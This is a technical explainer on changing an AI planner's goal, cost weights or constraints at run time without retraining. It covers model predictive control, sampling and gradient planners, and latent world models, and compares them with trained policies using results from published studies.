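# Changing an AI planner's objective or constraints at run time, without retraining

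## What is planned at each step, and what is stored in a trained policy?

A machine that acts over time, such as a mobile robot, a chemical plant's controller or a chess program, can choose its actions in two broad ways. A *planner* uses a model of the world to predict where various sequences of actions would lead, scores each prediction, and takes the first action of the best sequence. A *trained policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the present situation directly to an action; the searching and scoring took place earlier, during training. The two can behave identically while the task stays the same, but they differ in how they adapt when someone changes it after the machine has gone into service, for example by setting a new destination, a different balance between speed and energy, or a new limit. A planner can in principle score its next predictions by the new standard,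 whereas a policy has the old standard built into its weights and usually needs more training, unless its designers prepared for the change. The size of the planner's advantage depends on which other parts of the machine were trained on the old task.

### A delivery robot

For a robot that carries parcels along pavements, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, heading, speed and battery charge, and the people nearby. An *action* is a command to the wheels. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. In the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) write this rule as a function of the state, the action and a random variable, which for the robot would cover gusts of wind and pedestrians who change direction unexpectedly.

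A *reward* is a number that the machine receives at each step, and a *cost* is a reward with the sign reversed. Control engineers tend to minimize the total cost over time and machine-learning researchers to maximize the total reward, which is equivalent. Since the total can be infinite if a run never ends, both groups often multiply the reward or cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now.

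Hardt and Recht stress that engineers design cost functions, partly to get the behavior they want and partly to keep the problem solvable. The dynamics, such as how wheels grip wet pavement, are physical facts that don't depend on the objective, so one would hope to reuse a model of them when the objective changes.

### The planning problem

The standard form of such planning in engineering is *model predictive control* (MPC). With slight changes of notation, the problem that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out is this. From the current state $s$, find the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ that solve

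$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k c(x_k, a_k) + \gamma^H V(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k), \qquad h(x_k, a_k) \ge 0.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step and $f$ is the model, usually a simplified one that leaves out the randomness. The function $h$ expresses the *constraints*, limits that a plan must respect whatever it costs. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $V$, the *terminal value*, stands for everything that happens afterwards. (In a problem stated in costs, $V$ is the cost still to come. In one stated in rewards it is the reward still to come, and the minimum becomes a maximum.)

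The robot measures its state, solves the problem, carries out $a_0$, and discards the rest of the plan. It then measures its new state and solves the problem again. Some planners carry out the first few actions before replanning. Each new measurement corrects errors in the model's last prediction, and Hardt and Recht credit this feedback for the frequent success of MPC with inaccurate models.

Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* documents a planner that steers wheeled robots. By default, the planner plans 56 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead, or 2.8 seconds in total. At the default top speed of 0.5 meters per second, the robot travels 1.4 meters in that time. In the example configuration, the planner compares 2,000 candidate trajectories 30 times a second.

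A planner that looks only 1.4 meters ahead cannot detect that a street is a dead end. In the MPC problem, the terminal value $V$ accounts for what lies beyond the plan. Nav2 instead uses a separate program to draw a route, and some of the cost terms favor progress along it. Reiter and colleagues explain that a good $V$ permits a short horizon, while a longer horizon makes the quality of $V$ less important but takes more computing time. They add that many engineers using a long horizon set $V$ to zero.

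### What training leaves behind

A *policy* is any rule that maps a state to an action, so the MPC loop defines one too. Unlike the MPC loop, a trained policy does not solve an optimization problem each time it acts. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls this *amortized*, a word for spreading out a cost, because the optimization is done once, in training, across many states, and each later decision takes one pass through a network. By his definition, a fully amortized model does not use the objective after training.

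Using a trained network instead of search can save a lot of computation. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaced step-by-step search in a learned world model with a learned network. This reduced the computation needed for planning by a factor of 100 to 130 and matched or beat the search's success rate in seven of eight test settings. A planner kept for its flexibility needs extra computation on that order at every decision.

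Training often produces a second object, the *value function*, which gives the total future cost or reward to expect from each state. The best achievable value satisfies Bellman's equation, which Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, takes as the common root of both fields:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \{\, c(s,a) + \gamma V^*(f(s,a)) \,\}.$$

The cost $c$ appears on the right-hand side at every state, so changing it in one place can change the solution at every state from which the robot might reach that place.

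Suppose the robot is at a junction from which the road takes 80 seconds and the towpath takes 100, and cost is undiscounted time. The stored value at the junction is 80, and the trained policy chooses the road. After complaints from a school, the firm adds a charge of 30 to the road, which raises its cost to 110. A planner whose horizon reaches the end of both routes switches to the towpath at its next decision, but the trained policy still chooses the road. The stored value is still 80, though the correct value is now 100, and the values at all the corners leading up to the junction are wrong too. Hardt and Recht remark that one can run a finished policy of this kind "without any knowledge of the reward or dynamics functions". This is convenient, but it also means that changing the reward function does not change what the policy does.

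Many systems both store a trained policy and plan at each step. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a trained network that can choose a move instantly. As Bertsekas points out, the network's moves are too inaccurate to play directly. The program instead searches many moves ahead and applies a trained position evaluator at the end of the search, which is effectively MPC with a learned terminal value.

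### Kinds of change

A planner's objective is an explicit function that a person can edit. In Nav2, it is a list of named terms with weights, which by default are 5 for nearness to the goal, 10 for keeping to the route and 5 for driving forwards. A trained network has no such list. Training on the old objective shaped millions of parameters, and no single one of them controls keeping to the route.

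An *objective swap* replaces the goal, cost function or constraints after training, while the dynamics stay the same. There are several kinds, each changing a different part of the MPC problem.

| Change | For the delivery robot | Part of the problem that changes |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Another doorstep | The target inside $c$ |
| New cost weights | Battery use counts double | The coefficients inside $c$ |
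| Entirely new cost | Least noise, which $c$ never measured | The function $c$ itself |
| New or stricter constraint | Never above 0.3 m/s near the school | $h$ |
| New dynamics (no objective swap) | Ice, or a heavier load | $f$ |

A planner handles the first three kinds of change in much the same way, provided its model predicts the quantity that the new cost measures. For example, a robot whose model doesn't predict noise cannot plan to be quiet. The difference between new weights and a new cost is far larger for learned components, because some of them can adapt to new weights on cost terms they were trained with but not to a new term.

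Engineers often write a constraint into the cost function as a penalty, which lets the planner break the limit when other terms outweigh the penalty. If each step above 0.3 m/s only adds a penalty, the planner will speed past the school when the parcel is late enough. Nav2 treats even a collision as a cost, a million by default in one of the terms, but separately checks that the chosen trajectory stays free of collisions for the next two seconds. According to its documentation, if obstacles have too much weight relative to progress, the robot may not leave open space, because staying there has a lower total cost.

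Sometimes no weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example, in which $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$ and the goal is to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the answer is the largest $x$ within the limit, $\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Suppose we drop the limit and minimize $\cos x + w \sin x$ instead. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. For any $w$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $w$ above 1, it is at 0, which is well within the limit, but $\cos x$ is 1, higher than necessary. At $w = 1$ the two ends tie, so no weight gives $\pi/6$.

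In this example, a penalty on only the excess, $w \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$, does give $\pi/6$ once $w$ is above about 1.73. Reiter and colleagues state that with such an exact penalty and a high enough weight, the plan satisfies the constraint whenever some plan can. Still, an operator can specify a speed limit directly in meters per second but has to guess a weight. Ramirez and colleagues are writing about training networks, where testing each weight takes a full training run, and in one of their examples the search took seven. A planner's operator can try another weight at the next decision, but the vehicle may already have acted on the first guess on a real street.

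A change in the dynamics is a different problem from a change in the objective. If the pavement ices over, the planner still has the right objective, but its model predicts the wrong outcomes, so it misranks its candidate plans. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies this case. Its method is the opposite of an objective swap, because it freezes the learned reward predictor, which keeps the objective fixed, and continues training the dynamics predictor while the system runs. Evidence that planners cope well with changed dynamics, such as ice, is therefore not evidence that they cope well with a changed objective, such as a new address, or vice versa.

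### Which parts carry the old objective

In a table comparing the two approaches, Reiter and colleagues describe MPC's adaptability as "inherent" and say that reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a policy from rewards, "needs retraining". They call the comparison simplified. It best fits the MPC of engineering textbooks, where a person derives the model from physics and chooses the terminal value by hand, so no part of the system has been trained on the old objective. Planners in machine learning often combine several trained networks, so the adaptability of each part has to be judged separately.

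*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the clean case. It trains a *world model*, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, on recordings of camera images and actions, without rewards or a specified task. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers (a *latent* state), and a second predicts the next latent state. The user supplies the objective only at planning time, as a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner minimizes the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of that picture. The user can change the goal by supplying another picture. However, a picture can't easily specify how the outcome should be reached, such as quietly.

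TD-MPC, from *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), also plans at each step, but its objective is much less cleanly separated from what it learns in training. It learns a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a terminal value and a policy that suggests promising action sequences to the search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts five networks in its successor, TD-MPC2: those four and an encoder. The reward predictor, terminal value and policy are all designed around the training reward.

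The encoder and the dynamics model also depend partly on the original reward. According to *Valdi* (2026), TD-MPC trains all its components jointly on reward prediction, value learning and consistent prediction of latent states. The latent state may therefore omit details that never affected the old reward, such as which stretches of pavement are noisy, and editing the cost later won't restore them. According to the economics survey, nothing keeps a model trained only on value targets accurate once the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. TD-MPC's prediction loss gives it some protection, but changing the objective is likely to change the policy's behavior.

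An agent can have a world model and still act from a trained policy. Dreamer agents learn a world model and use it to train a policy, but *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) notes that they do not plan through the model when they act. Changing their objective therefore requires retraining, as with other trained policies, although the world model might make the retraining easier.

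So a planner's model may well remain valid when the objective changes, while every other learned part of the agent may still reflect the old objective. If an engineer changes only the reward function in TD-MPC, the planner scores the first $H$ steps of each plan with the new reward and everything after them with a *stale value function*, one learned for the earlier objective. Whether the robot sets off for the new address then depends on which of the two contributes more to the differences in score between plans.

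## How does a planner take on a new goal or cost without retraining?

The simplest case is a planner with a model and a cost function but no learned terminal value, which would complicate a change of objective. This planner uses the objective only when it scores the trajectories predicted by the model, so the model and the procedure that proposes candidate plans can stay the same.

### Searching by sampling

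A delivery robot that plans 25 wheel commands ahead cannot try every possible plan. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) starts with random plans and improves them in rounds. For each command, the planner keeps a bell curve. The mean of the curve is the current best guess, and the standard deviation sets how far from that guess the planner samples. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ command sequences at random from the curves.
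2. Predict the trajectory of each with the model and add up its cost.
3. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, the *elites*.
4. Reset each curve to the mean and standard deviation of the elites.

The curves usually narrow from round to round, and the final means serve as the plan. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners with $N = 300$, $K = 30$ and 30 rounds, or 9,000 predicted trajectories per plan. Only step 2 uses the objective.

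*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), the method in Nav2's controller, uses all the candidates instead of a chosen few. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track. The planner starts from the unexecuted part of its previous plan, adds random perturbations to it, and predicts the cost $S_i$ of each perturbed version. It then gives each version the weight

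$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-S_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-S_j/\lambda)}$$

and adds the weighted average of the perturbations to the plan. After some smoothing, the car carries out the first command, and the rest of the plan becomes the starting point for the next search. Sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the model per second, which is why Williams and colleagues ran the predictions in parallel on a graphics processor.

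The *temperature* $\lambda$ controls how strongly the planner favors low-cost trajectories. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-cost trajectory. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result is close to an unweighted average.

Suppose the robot's current plan is to go straight, and the model has predicted three trajectories. Goal A is a doorstep on the left, and goal B is a doorstep on the right. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are as follows.

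| First steering command | Cost under A | Weight under A | Cost under B | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 1 | 0.705 | 4 | 0.035 |
| Straight on | 2 | 0.260 | 2 | 0.260 |
| 20° right | 4 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.705 |

The three predictions are the same under both goals, but the weighted average is 13.4° to the left under goal A and 13.4° to the right under goal B.

The scale of the new cost matters too. If the costs under B were 40, 20 and 10, the cheapest trajectory would get more than 99.99% of the weight. If they were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the robot would steer only about 2° to the right. So an engineer who replaces a cost in meters with one in euros may have to reset $\lambda$. CEM doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the candidates' ranking by cost.

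Some planners use gradients instead of random samples. If the model and the cost are smooth functions, the planner can calculate how a small change in each command would change the total cost, then adjust all the commands at once to lower it. Neural networks are trained with the same calculation, but here the network's weights stay fixed and the plan changes. The gradient planner that Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested in *AdaJEPA* starts with every command at zero and takes 100 such steps. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) recommends gradients because random sampling ignores this information about which way to search. However, not every new cost has a useful gradient. A fixed cost for entering a school zone is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. MPPI needs only the cost's value, not its gradient,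 so it can handle the abrupt costs that keep a car on its track, as Williams and colleagues point out.

### Getting a new objective into a latent model

Nav2 represents position and speed as named quantities, so an engineer can write a cost in terms of them. A latent world model instead predicts a list of unlabeled numbers (192 in *JEPA-TTT*), and no one can write a constraint like "stay below 0.3 m/s" in terms of those. There are three common ways to specify a goal or cost for such a model.

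The simplest way to give a planner a new goal is with a goal image. LeWorldModel does this, scoring a plan by how close its final latent state is to that of the image. Wang and colleagues give every predicted step its own weight in this cost, so a user can also ask for closeness to the goal throughout the plan. Using a goal image requires a picture of the finished task and an encoder for which a smaller latent distance to the goal means more progress. If the encoder maps two front doors to similar latent states, a robot may deliver to the wrong one.

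Alternatively, the model can predict a few named variables alongside its latent state, and the user can write a formula over them. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, modified a Dreamer agent in this way. In one of their tasks, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms, and the named variables are its coordinates $x$ and $y$. The network outputs a probability for each column and each row, and the reward depends on nothing else:

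$$P(\text{reward} = 1) = P(x = x_{\text{goal}}) \cdot P(y = y_{\text{goal}}).$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the predicted reward is 0.72. To move the goal, the user changes $x_{\text{goal}}$ and $y_{\text{goal}}$. The user must make the same change in the rule for when an episode ends, or the model will still predict an ending at the old goal. The variables must be chosen before training, and the method works reliably only with labels for their values.

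The third way is a *reward head*, a small network that maps a latent state to a score. *JEPA-TTT* fits one to camera images with known scores and leaves the encoder unchanged. Its planner then needs no goal image. A reward head can express objectives that nobody knows how to write as a formula, but each new objective requires scored examples and a training run. That run is much smaller than retraining the world model, but switching to a new goal image or formula requires no training at all.

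Whichever method the engineer uses, changing the objective works only if the planner can compute the new cost from the model's predictions, the model is accurate in the states the agent will reach under the new objective, and the search can find good action sequences.

### A cost that the model can compute

In the four-room task, the named variables include the agent's position but not the direction it faces. The agent needs to know its direction in order to move, and the latent state can hold it, but a user cannot write a reward for reaching the goal facing north. Tamassia and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers only to tasks that can be expressed in the chosen vocabulary.

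Even a variable in the vocabulary may not mean what its name suggests. Without labels, the network can learn any internal code that predicts the training reward, and a new formula would then reward the wrong places. When Tamassia and colleagues labeled only the centers of the rooms, the network could still identify the agent's location as one of the labeled places when the agent was somewhere else, and the planner would then plan for a reward that wasn't there. They added a penalty on overconfident predictions to discourage this.

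Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, addressed the same problem for agents that read and write text. Their method, StateFactory, uses a language model to rewrite each observation as a list of objects with separate attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It rewrites the goal in the same form, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. They compared StateFactory with trained reward models on 2,454 recorded trajectories from five text environments, using an error measure that is 0 for a perfect prediction of progress and 0.707 for an uncorrelated one. A reward model trained on web shopping had an error of 0.242 there and 0.707 on household tasks. On average, models trained on one environment had 138% higher error in the others. StateFactory, with no training on any of the five, averaged 0.297, close to the 0.282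 of a model trained on all of them.

Much of that accuracy comes from separating each object's attributes. The error was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.35 with one description per object, and 0.30 with separate attributes. In a single description such as "blue mug on the table", the color obscures a change of location. There is less evidence that StateFactory helps an agent plan. The measured gains, such as a rise in success from 34% to 56% on household tasks, come from ranking actions that a language model proposed. Shen and colleagues offer only a preliminary case study of search through a learned world model's predictions.

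### A model that is accurate where the agent goes

A new objective can send an agent to places that are rare or absent in the model's training data. For example, a robot that has only delivered along main roads may have a poor model of a stepped alley. Search makes this problem worse because it selects plans with a low predicted cost, including plans whose cost the model has underestimated. The more candidates the planner compares, the more of these errors it can find.

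Tian and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They ran CEM with DINO-WM, a world model used to plan toward goal images, and executed the current plan after every round. The model stayed the same across all 148 problems, each of which had its own start and goal. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

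The cause was an error in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moved twice as far per action as in the stored positions, so the model learned to underestimate how far an action would move the agent, and the search settled on actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82%. The problem also occurred on tasks other than Wall. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

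The predicted cost can't be used to tell good plans from bad ones, because the search has already made it low for both. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from pairs of successive predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. Replanning also helps a great deal. Unmodified CEM solved 88% when it used only ten rounds per search and made a second plan after running the first.

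Gradient-based planners have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that they often propose action sequences unlike any in the training data, where the world model makes large errors. Its remedy is to train the model further on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories.

Several methods from 2026 correct the dynamics model while the agent is working. They all leave the objective fixed, so none tests an objective swap. In AdaJEPA, the agent carries out the first few actions of its plan, compares the result with the prediction, makes one small training update to a few layers, and plans again toward the same goal image. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, this raised a gradient planner's success rate from 53% to 66%, or to 79% when Wang and colleagues updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. They note that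 the method cannot fully make up for features missing from the original training.

AdaJEPA discards its updates after each episode, whereas *JEPA-TTT* keeps them. Over 500 episodes with altered dynamics, *JEPA-TTT* cut prediction error by 83% on average and raised the average best planning score from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some examples, the uncorrected model ranks two plans in the wrong order and the corrected model ranks them correctly. Both models use the same reward head, so the reversal comes entirely from their dynamics.

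A model that learns only from the actions an agent has taken can remain wrong about the actions that would have reached the goal. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) addresses this with OpTTA, which adds the planner's own cost, the predicted distance to the goal, to AdaJEPA's update. The update then also changes the model to reduce this cost, which deliberately makes the model optimistic. The agent tries the promising plan, and if the plan fails, the observed result corrects the model. When the images or the environment differed from training, OpTTA raised success by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's update. On altered images of a two-room task, both methods did worse than not updating the model.

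A goal is easy to swap when it is separate from the model, and OpTTA weakens that separation. It keeps the goal fixed but lets it influence the model's weights, so a model adapted for one doorstep may be too optimistic about routes to that doorstep. Mete and colleagues restore the original weights after each task, which would also be a sensible precaution after a change of goal. All three methods also learn from actions the agent has already carried out, so the robot has to enter the alley before it can correct its model of it.

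### A search that finds good plans

A planner can fail even with a perfect model. Tamassia and colleagues gave their agents new goals and let them plan by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches further. With 256 tree expansions per step, the agents with fully labeled variables succeeded in 75.6% of the tests. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised this to 79.3%, so a perfect model would have prevented only a small share of the failures.

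The agents failed mainly when the goal was far away. In the larger grid, the fully labeled agents always reached the new goal from near and medium distances, but only 22% of the time from the farthest start. In a three-dimensional version of the rooms, success from the farthest start was 67%. It fell to zero in a variant that had a different goal area and halved the size of steps and turns, so a plan needed many more actions.

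The reward in these tasks is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so a search can't tell which candidates are better until one reaches the goal. If all candidates have the same cost, MPPI gives them equal weight, and the average of many random perturbations is close to zero. The robot then keeps to the plan it made for the old goal. A graded cost, such as the distance remaining, lets the search compare candidates that don't reach the goal, but it can also lead the robot into a dead end near the goal. For the hard cases, Tamassia and colleagues used retraining. They trained a new policy inside the world model with the new formula as its reward, which needs no new experience of the environment.

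Starting each search from the previous plan also causes difficulty when the goal changes abruptly. If the old plan heads east at full speed, small perturbations of it all head roughly east, even when the new address is to the west. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the temperature as balancing low expected cost against staying close to the initial distribution of plans, so a high temperature would slow the turn. To recover when a strong disturbance makes the old plan useless, Williams and colleagues' planner draws under 1% of its samples around zero instead of around the old plan. These samples could also help after a change of goal.

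Searching longer for a good plan also gives the planner more chances to find the model's errors. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that tripling the number of candidates brought no significant gain, and doubling the number of rounds lowered success. Even with their consistency check, going from 30 rounds to 60 reduced the success rate from 76% to 65%. They suggest a trial on about 50 problems, in which an engineer executes the plan after every round and counts the problems that an earlier plan solves but a later one does not. This requires a simulator, or a machine that can return to the same starting point each time.

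## How much better than a trained policy does a planner do when the task changes?

A planner can start using a new objective at its next decision, but it may still perform the new task badly. Measuring its advantage over a trained policy directly would require training both on the same data, giving both the new objective, and comparing their results without further training. Very few studies have done this. Most change the goal or the environment instead, or let the agents retrain after the change.

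### Reversing the sign of a cost

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, ran the most direct test. They compared six methods on 23 datasets of recorded movement in two simple worlds seen from above, where the agent is a single point. The recordings contain no rewards. Five of the methods use them to train a policy. The sixth, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), trains only an encoder and a dynamics model and then plans with MPPI. Its cost is the distance between each predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal image, added up over the horizon:

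$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert z_{\text{goal}} - \hat{z}_t \rVert.$$

PLDM has no value function and no trained policy to suggest plans, so nothing in it depends on an earlier objective.

Four of the trained policies are *goal-conditioned*: the network takes the goal as a second input and is trained on many goals. Such a policy can pursue a new goal immediately, but it can only reach goals. The fifth, HILP, is more flexible. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction through it.

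For the swap test, Sobal and colleagues added a pursuer. They gave PLDM the pursuer's state in place of the goal and reversed the sign of $C$, so the planner chose plans that took the agent far from the pursuer. They also reversed HILP's direction of movement. Neither method received any more training. The pursuer always took the shortest path, and the agent succeeded if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps, in a world 64 pixels wide. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned policies could not be tested this way because they cannot represent a state to avoid.

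This test does change the objective, but it covers only one new task and one competing method, in a simple environment where the agent has no momentum. The new cost is the old one with a minus sign, so the model already predicted everything needed to compute it. Sobal and colleagues did not train a policy specifically for evasion, so the test doesn't show how close the planner came to the best achievable result.

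On the original task, the planner, PLDM, had the lowest success rate. The agent had to pass through a door to reach a point in another room, and every method learned from 3 million good-quality recorded steps. PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of trials, HILP in 100%, and the four goal-conditioned policies in 86.0% to 96.4%. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from skilled trajectories because it learns the environment's dynamics rather than how to act. PLDM was also about 100 times slower, taking 13.44 seconds for a 200-step episode that took one of the goal-conditioned policies 0.12 seconds. For an agent that only has to reach goals and has plenty of good data, a trained policy was more successful and faster.

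### Earlier results from walking robots and games

Steering a point takes only two numbers per step, so a random search can easily find a good plan. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested planners on simulated bodies that are harder to control: an ant with eight degrees of freedom and a humanoid robot with 20. The planner had the reward function, so it did not have to discover the task. The planner compared 2,000 candidate plans, each 30 steps long. The candidates came either from random noise or from a *proposal* network, which had learned to imitate an agent that was already good at the task but was not given task details such as the target pose. The table gives the total rewards for planning with CEM.

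| Method | Ant, walking forward | Humanoid, walking forward | Humanoid, reaching target poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator, random candidates | 780 | 13 | 10 |
| Trained proposals without planning | 615 | 277 | 36 |
| Learned model, trained proposals | 1,222 | 338 | 100 |
| Fully trained agent | about 1,580 | about 480 | about 730 |

Even with a perfect model, the planner could not make the humanoid walk when its candidates were random. Proposals from an agent that had mastered the same task made a large difference, but after an objective swap, no agent has mastered the new task yet.

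Byravan and colleagues then reused components learned on one task for another, such as from walking forward to reaching target poses, and continued training. Reusing the dynamics model barely sped up learning compared with a well-tuned agent that did not plan, even when the old and new tasks were identical. Reusing the proposals on a different task slowed learning and lowered the final score, especially for the humanoid. For example, proposals learned from reaching poses were unlikely to include walking backward. A proposal network can therefore bias a planner toward its old task even when the model and reward function are right for the new one.

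Two other studies from DeepMind examined MuZero, an agent that combines tree search with a learned model, policy and value function. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared MuZero with and without search in games and simulated control tasks. Search helped most during training, because it produced better data and better targets for the policy to learn from. After training, searching before each move improved performance by only 7.4 percentage points over using the policy alone.

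Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man on mazes they had not seen. Search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator helped more, but the score still leveled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. They concluded that search needs a policy or value function that also works in the new setting. The scoring rules were the same in every maze, so this experiment changed the environment but not the objective.

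In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of generalization. *Procedural generalization* means coping with new layouts, appearances or goal positions while the reward function stays largely the same. *Task generalization* means coping with a new reward function in the same environment. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent built from the same code and network. The Q-learning agent learns the value of each action and does not plan.

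On unseen, procedurally generated levels of 16 video games, MuZero scored 0.50 and the Q-learning agent scored 0.36, where 1 is the highest possible score. The Q-learning agent reached 0.45 when it also learned a model during training but didn't use it to plan. So only about a third of MuZero's advantage came from planning, and the rest came from what the network learned by predicting.

To test task generalization, Anand and colleagues trained MuZero and a Q-learning agent on a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, then tested them on different ones. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of trials on new tasks and Q-learning in 6.8%. After training on 45, the figures were 17.7% and 10.8%. Planning helped, but MuZero still failed on most trials. Neither agent was given the new reward function, and MuZero's search relied on a reward predictor trained on the old tasks, so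 the low scores do not show how well a planner can do when it is given the new objective.

### Planners and policies in 2026

Recent planners search through latent world models trained without rewards, so they don't depend on old reward and value predictions as MuZero does. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these planners on a common platform, alongside a goal-conditioned policy trained to imitate the recorded actions. All of them learned from recordings. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives success rates in percent.

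| System | How it chooses actions | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Trained policy | 75 | 84 |
| LeWorldModel | Planning | 94 | 72 |
| PLDM | Planning | 78 | 62 |
| DINO-WM | Planning | 92 | 86 |

All three planners beat the policy on Push-T, though PLDM only narrowly. On Cube, two of them did clearly worse than the policy, and DINO-WM beat it by two percentage points, or one trial in 50. The goals came from the same recordings as the starting positions, so they were the kind the policy had trained for. Neither approach was consistently better at reaching new goals of a familiar kind in these tests.

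### How long planning takes

Planning has become much faster since DINO-WM, which represents each image as a grid of latent vectors and predicts all of them for every candidate plan. *WA-JEPA* (2026) measured 99 seconds for one DINO-WM plan on Push-T, using one graphics processor. LeWorldModel predicts a single short vector instead, and Maes and colleagues report that it plans in under a second. In a common Push-T setup, one plan covers 25 steps of movement, so planning takes less than 40 milliseconds per step on average if the agent carries out all 25 steps without correcting its course.

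Other methods speed up different parts of planning. *DDP-WM* (2026) cut DINO-WM's decision time on Push-T from 120 seconds to 16 and raised success from 90% to 98%. *PACE-WM* (2026) predicts the steps of a trajectory in parallel, rather than one at a time as a standard world model does. This made planning 10 to 13 times faster than with LeWorldModel, at 9 to 11 seconds for a batch of 50 environments. *WA-JEPA* refines its actions using feedback from its own predictions instead of using a sampling search. It reports that a Push-T plan takes about 1,113 trillion arithmetic operations with DINO-WM, 2.7 trillion with LeWorldModel and 0.05 trillion with its own method.

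Planning by gradients also saves time, because each improvement requires predicting one trajectory instead of hundreds. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tested two remedies for plans that exploit the model's errors. The one described earlier, further training on corrected trajectories, raised success on only one of the three tasks. The second, which was more effective, finds the small changes to each recorded step's latent state and action that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict correctly despite them. This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change, so the gradients are more reliable.

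With this second remedy, gradient planning took about a tenth as long as CEM. It succeeded in 98% of trials in a point maze and 96% on the Wall task, compared with 92% and 82% for CEM. Both methods succeeded in 92% of trials on Push-T, where planning a single sequence of actions took from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradients and from a few minutes to more than half an hour with CEM. The study used the slow DINO-WM model, and it is still unknown whether the method can run fast enough on a physical robot.

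A trained policy is still faster, but these savings make its speed advantage less important for slow tasks. A delivery robot can take a second to choose a new route, but a humanoid that is losing its balance has to react faster than that.

### Goals that are far away

Most of the success rates above are for goals about 25 steps away. In a reproduction that *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) analyzes, LeWorldModel's planner reached 94% of such goals in the two-room world but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) measured 36% at 100 steps under somewhat different settings. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), more computing time did not help LeWorldModel, whose success rate stayed at 40% across four search budgets.

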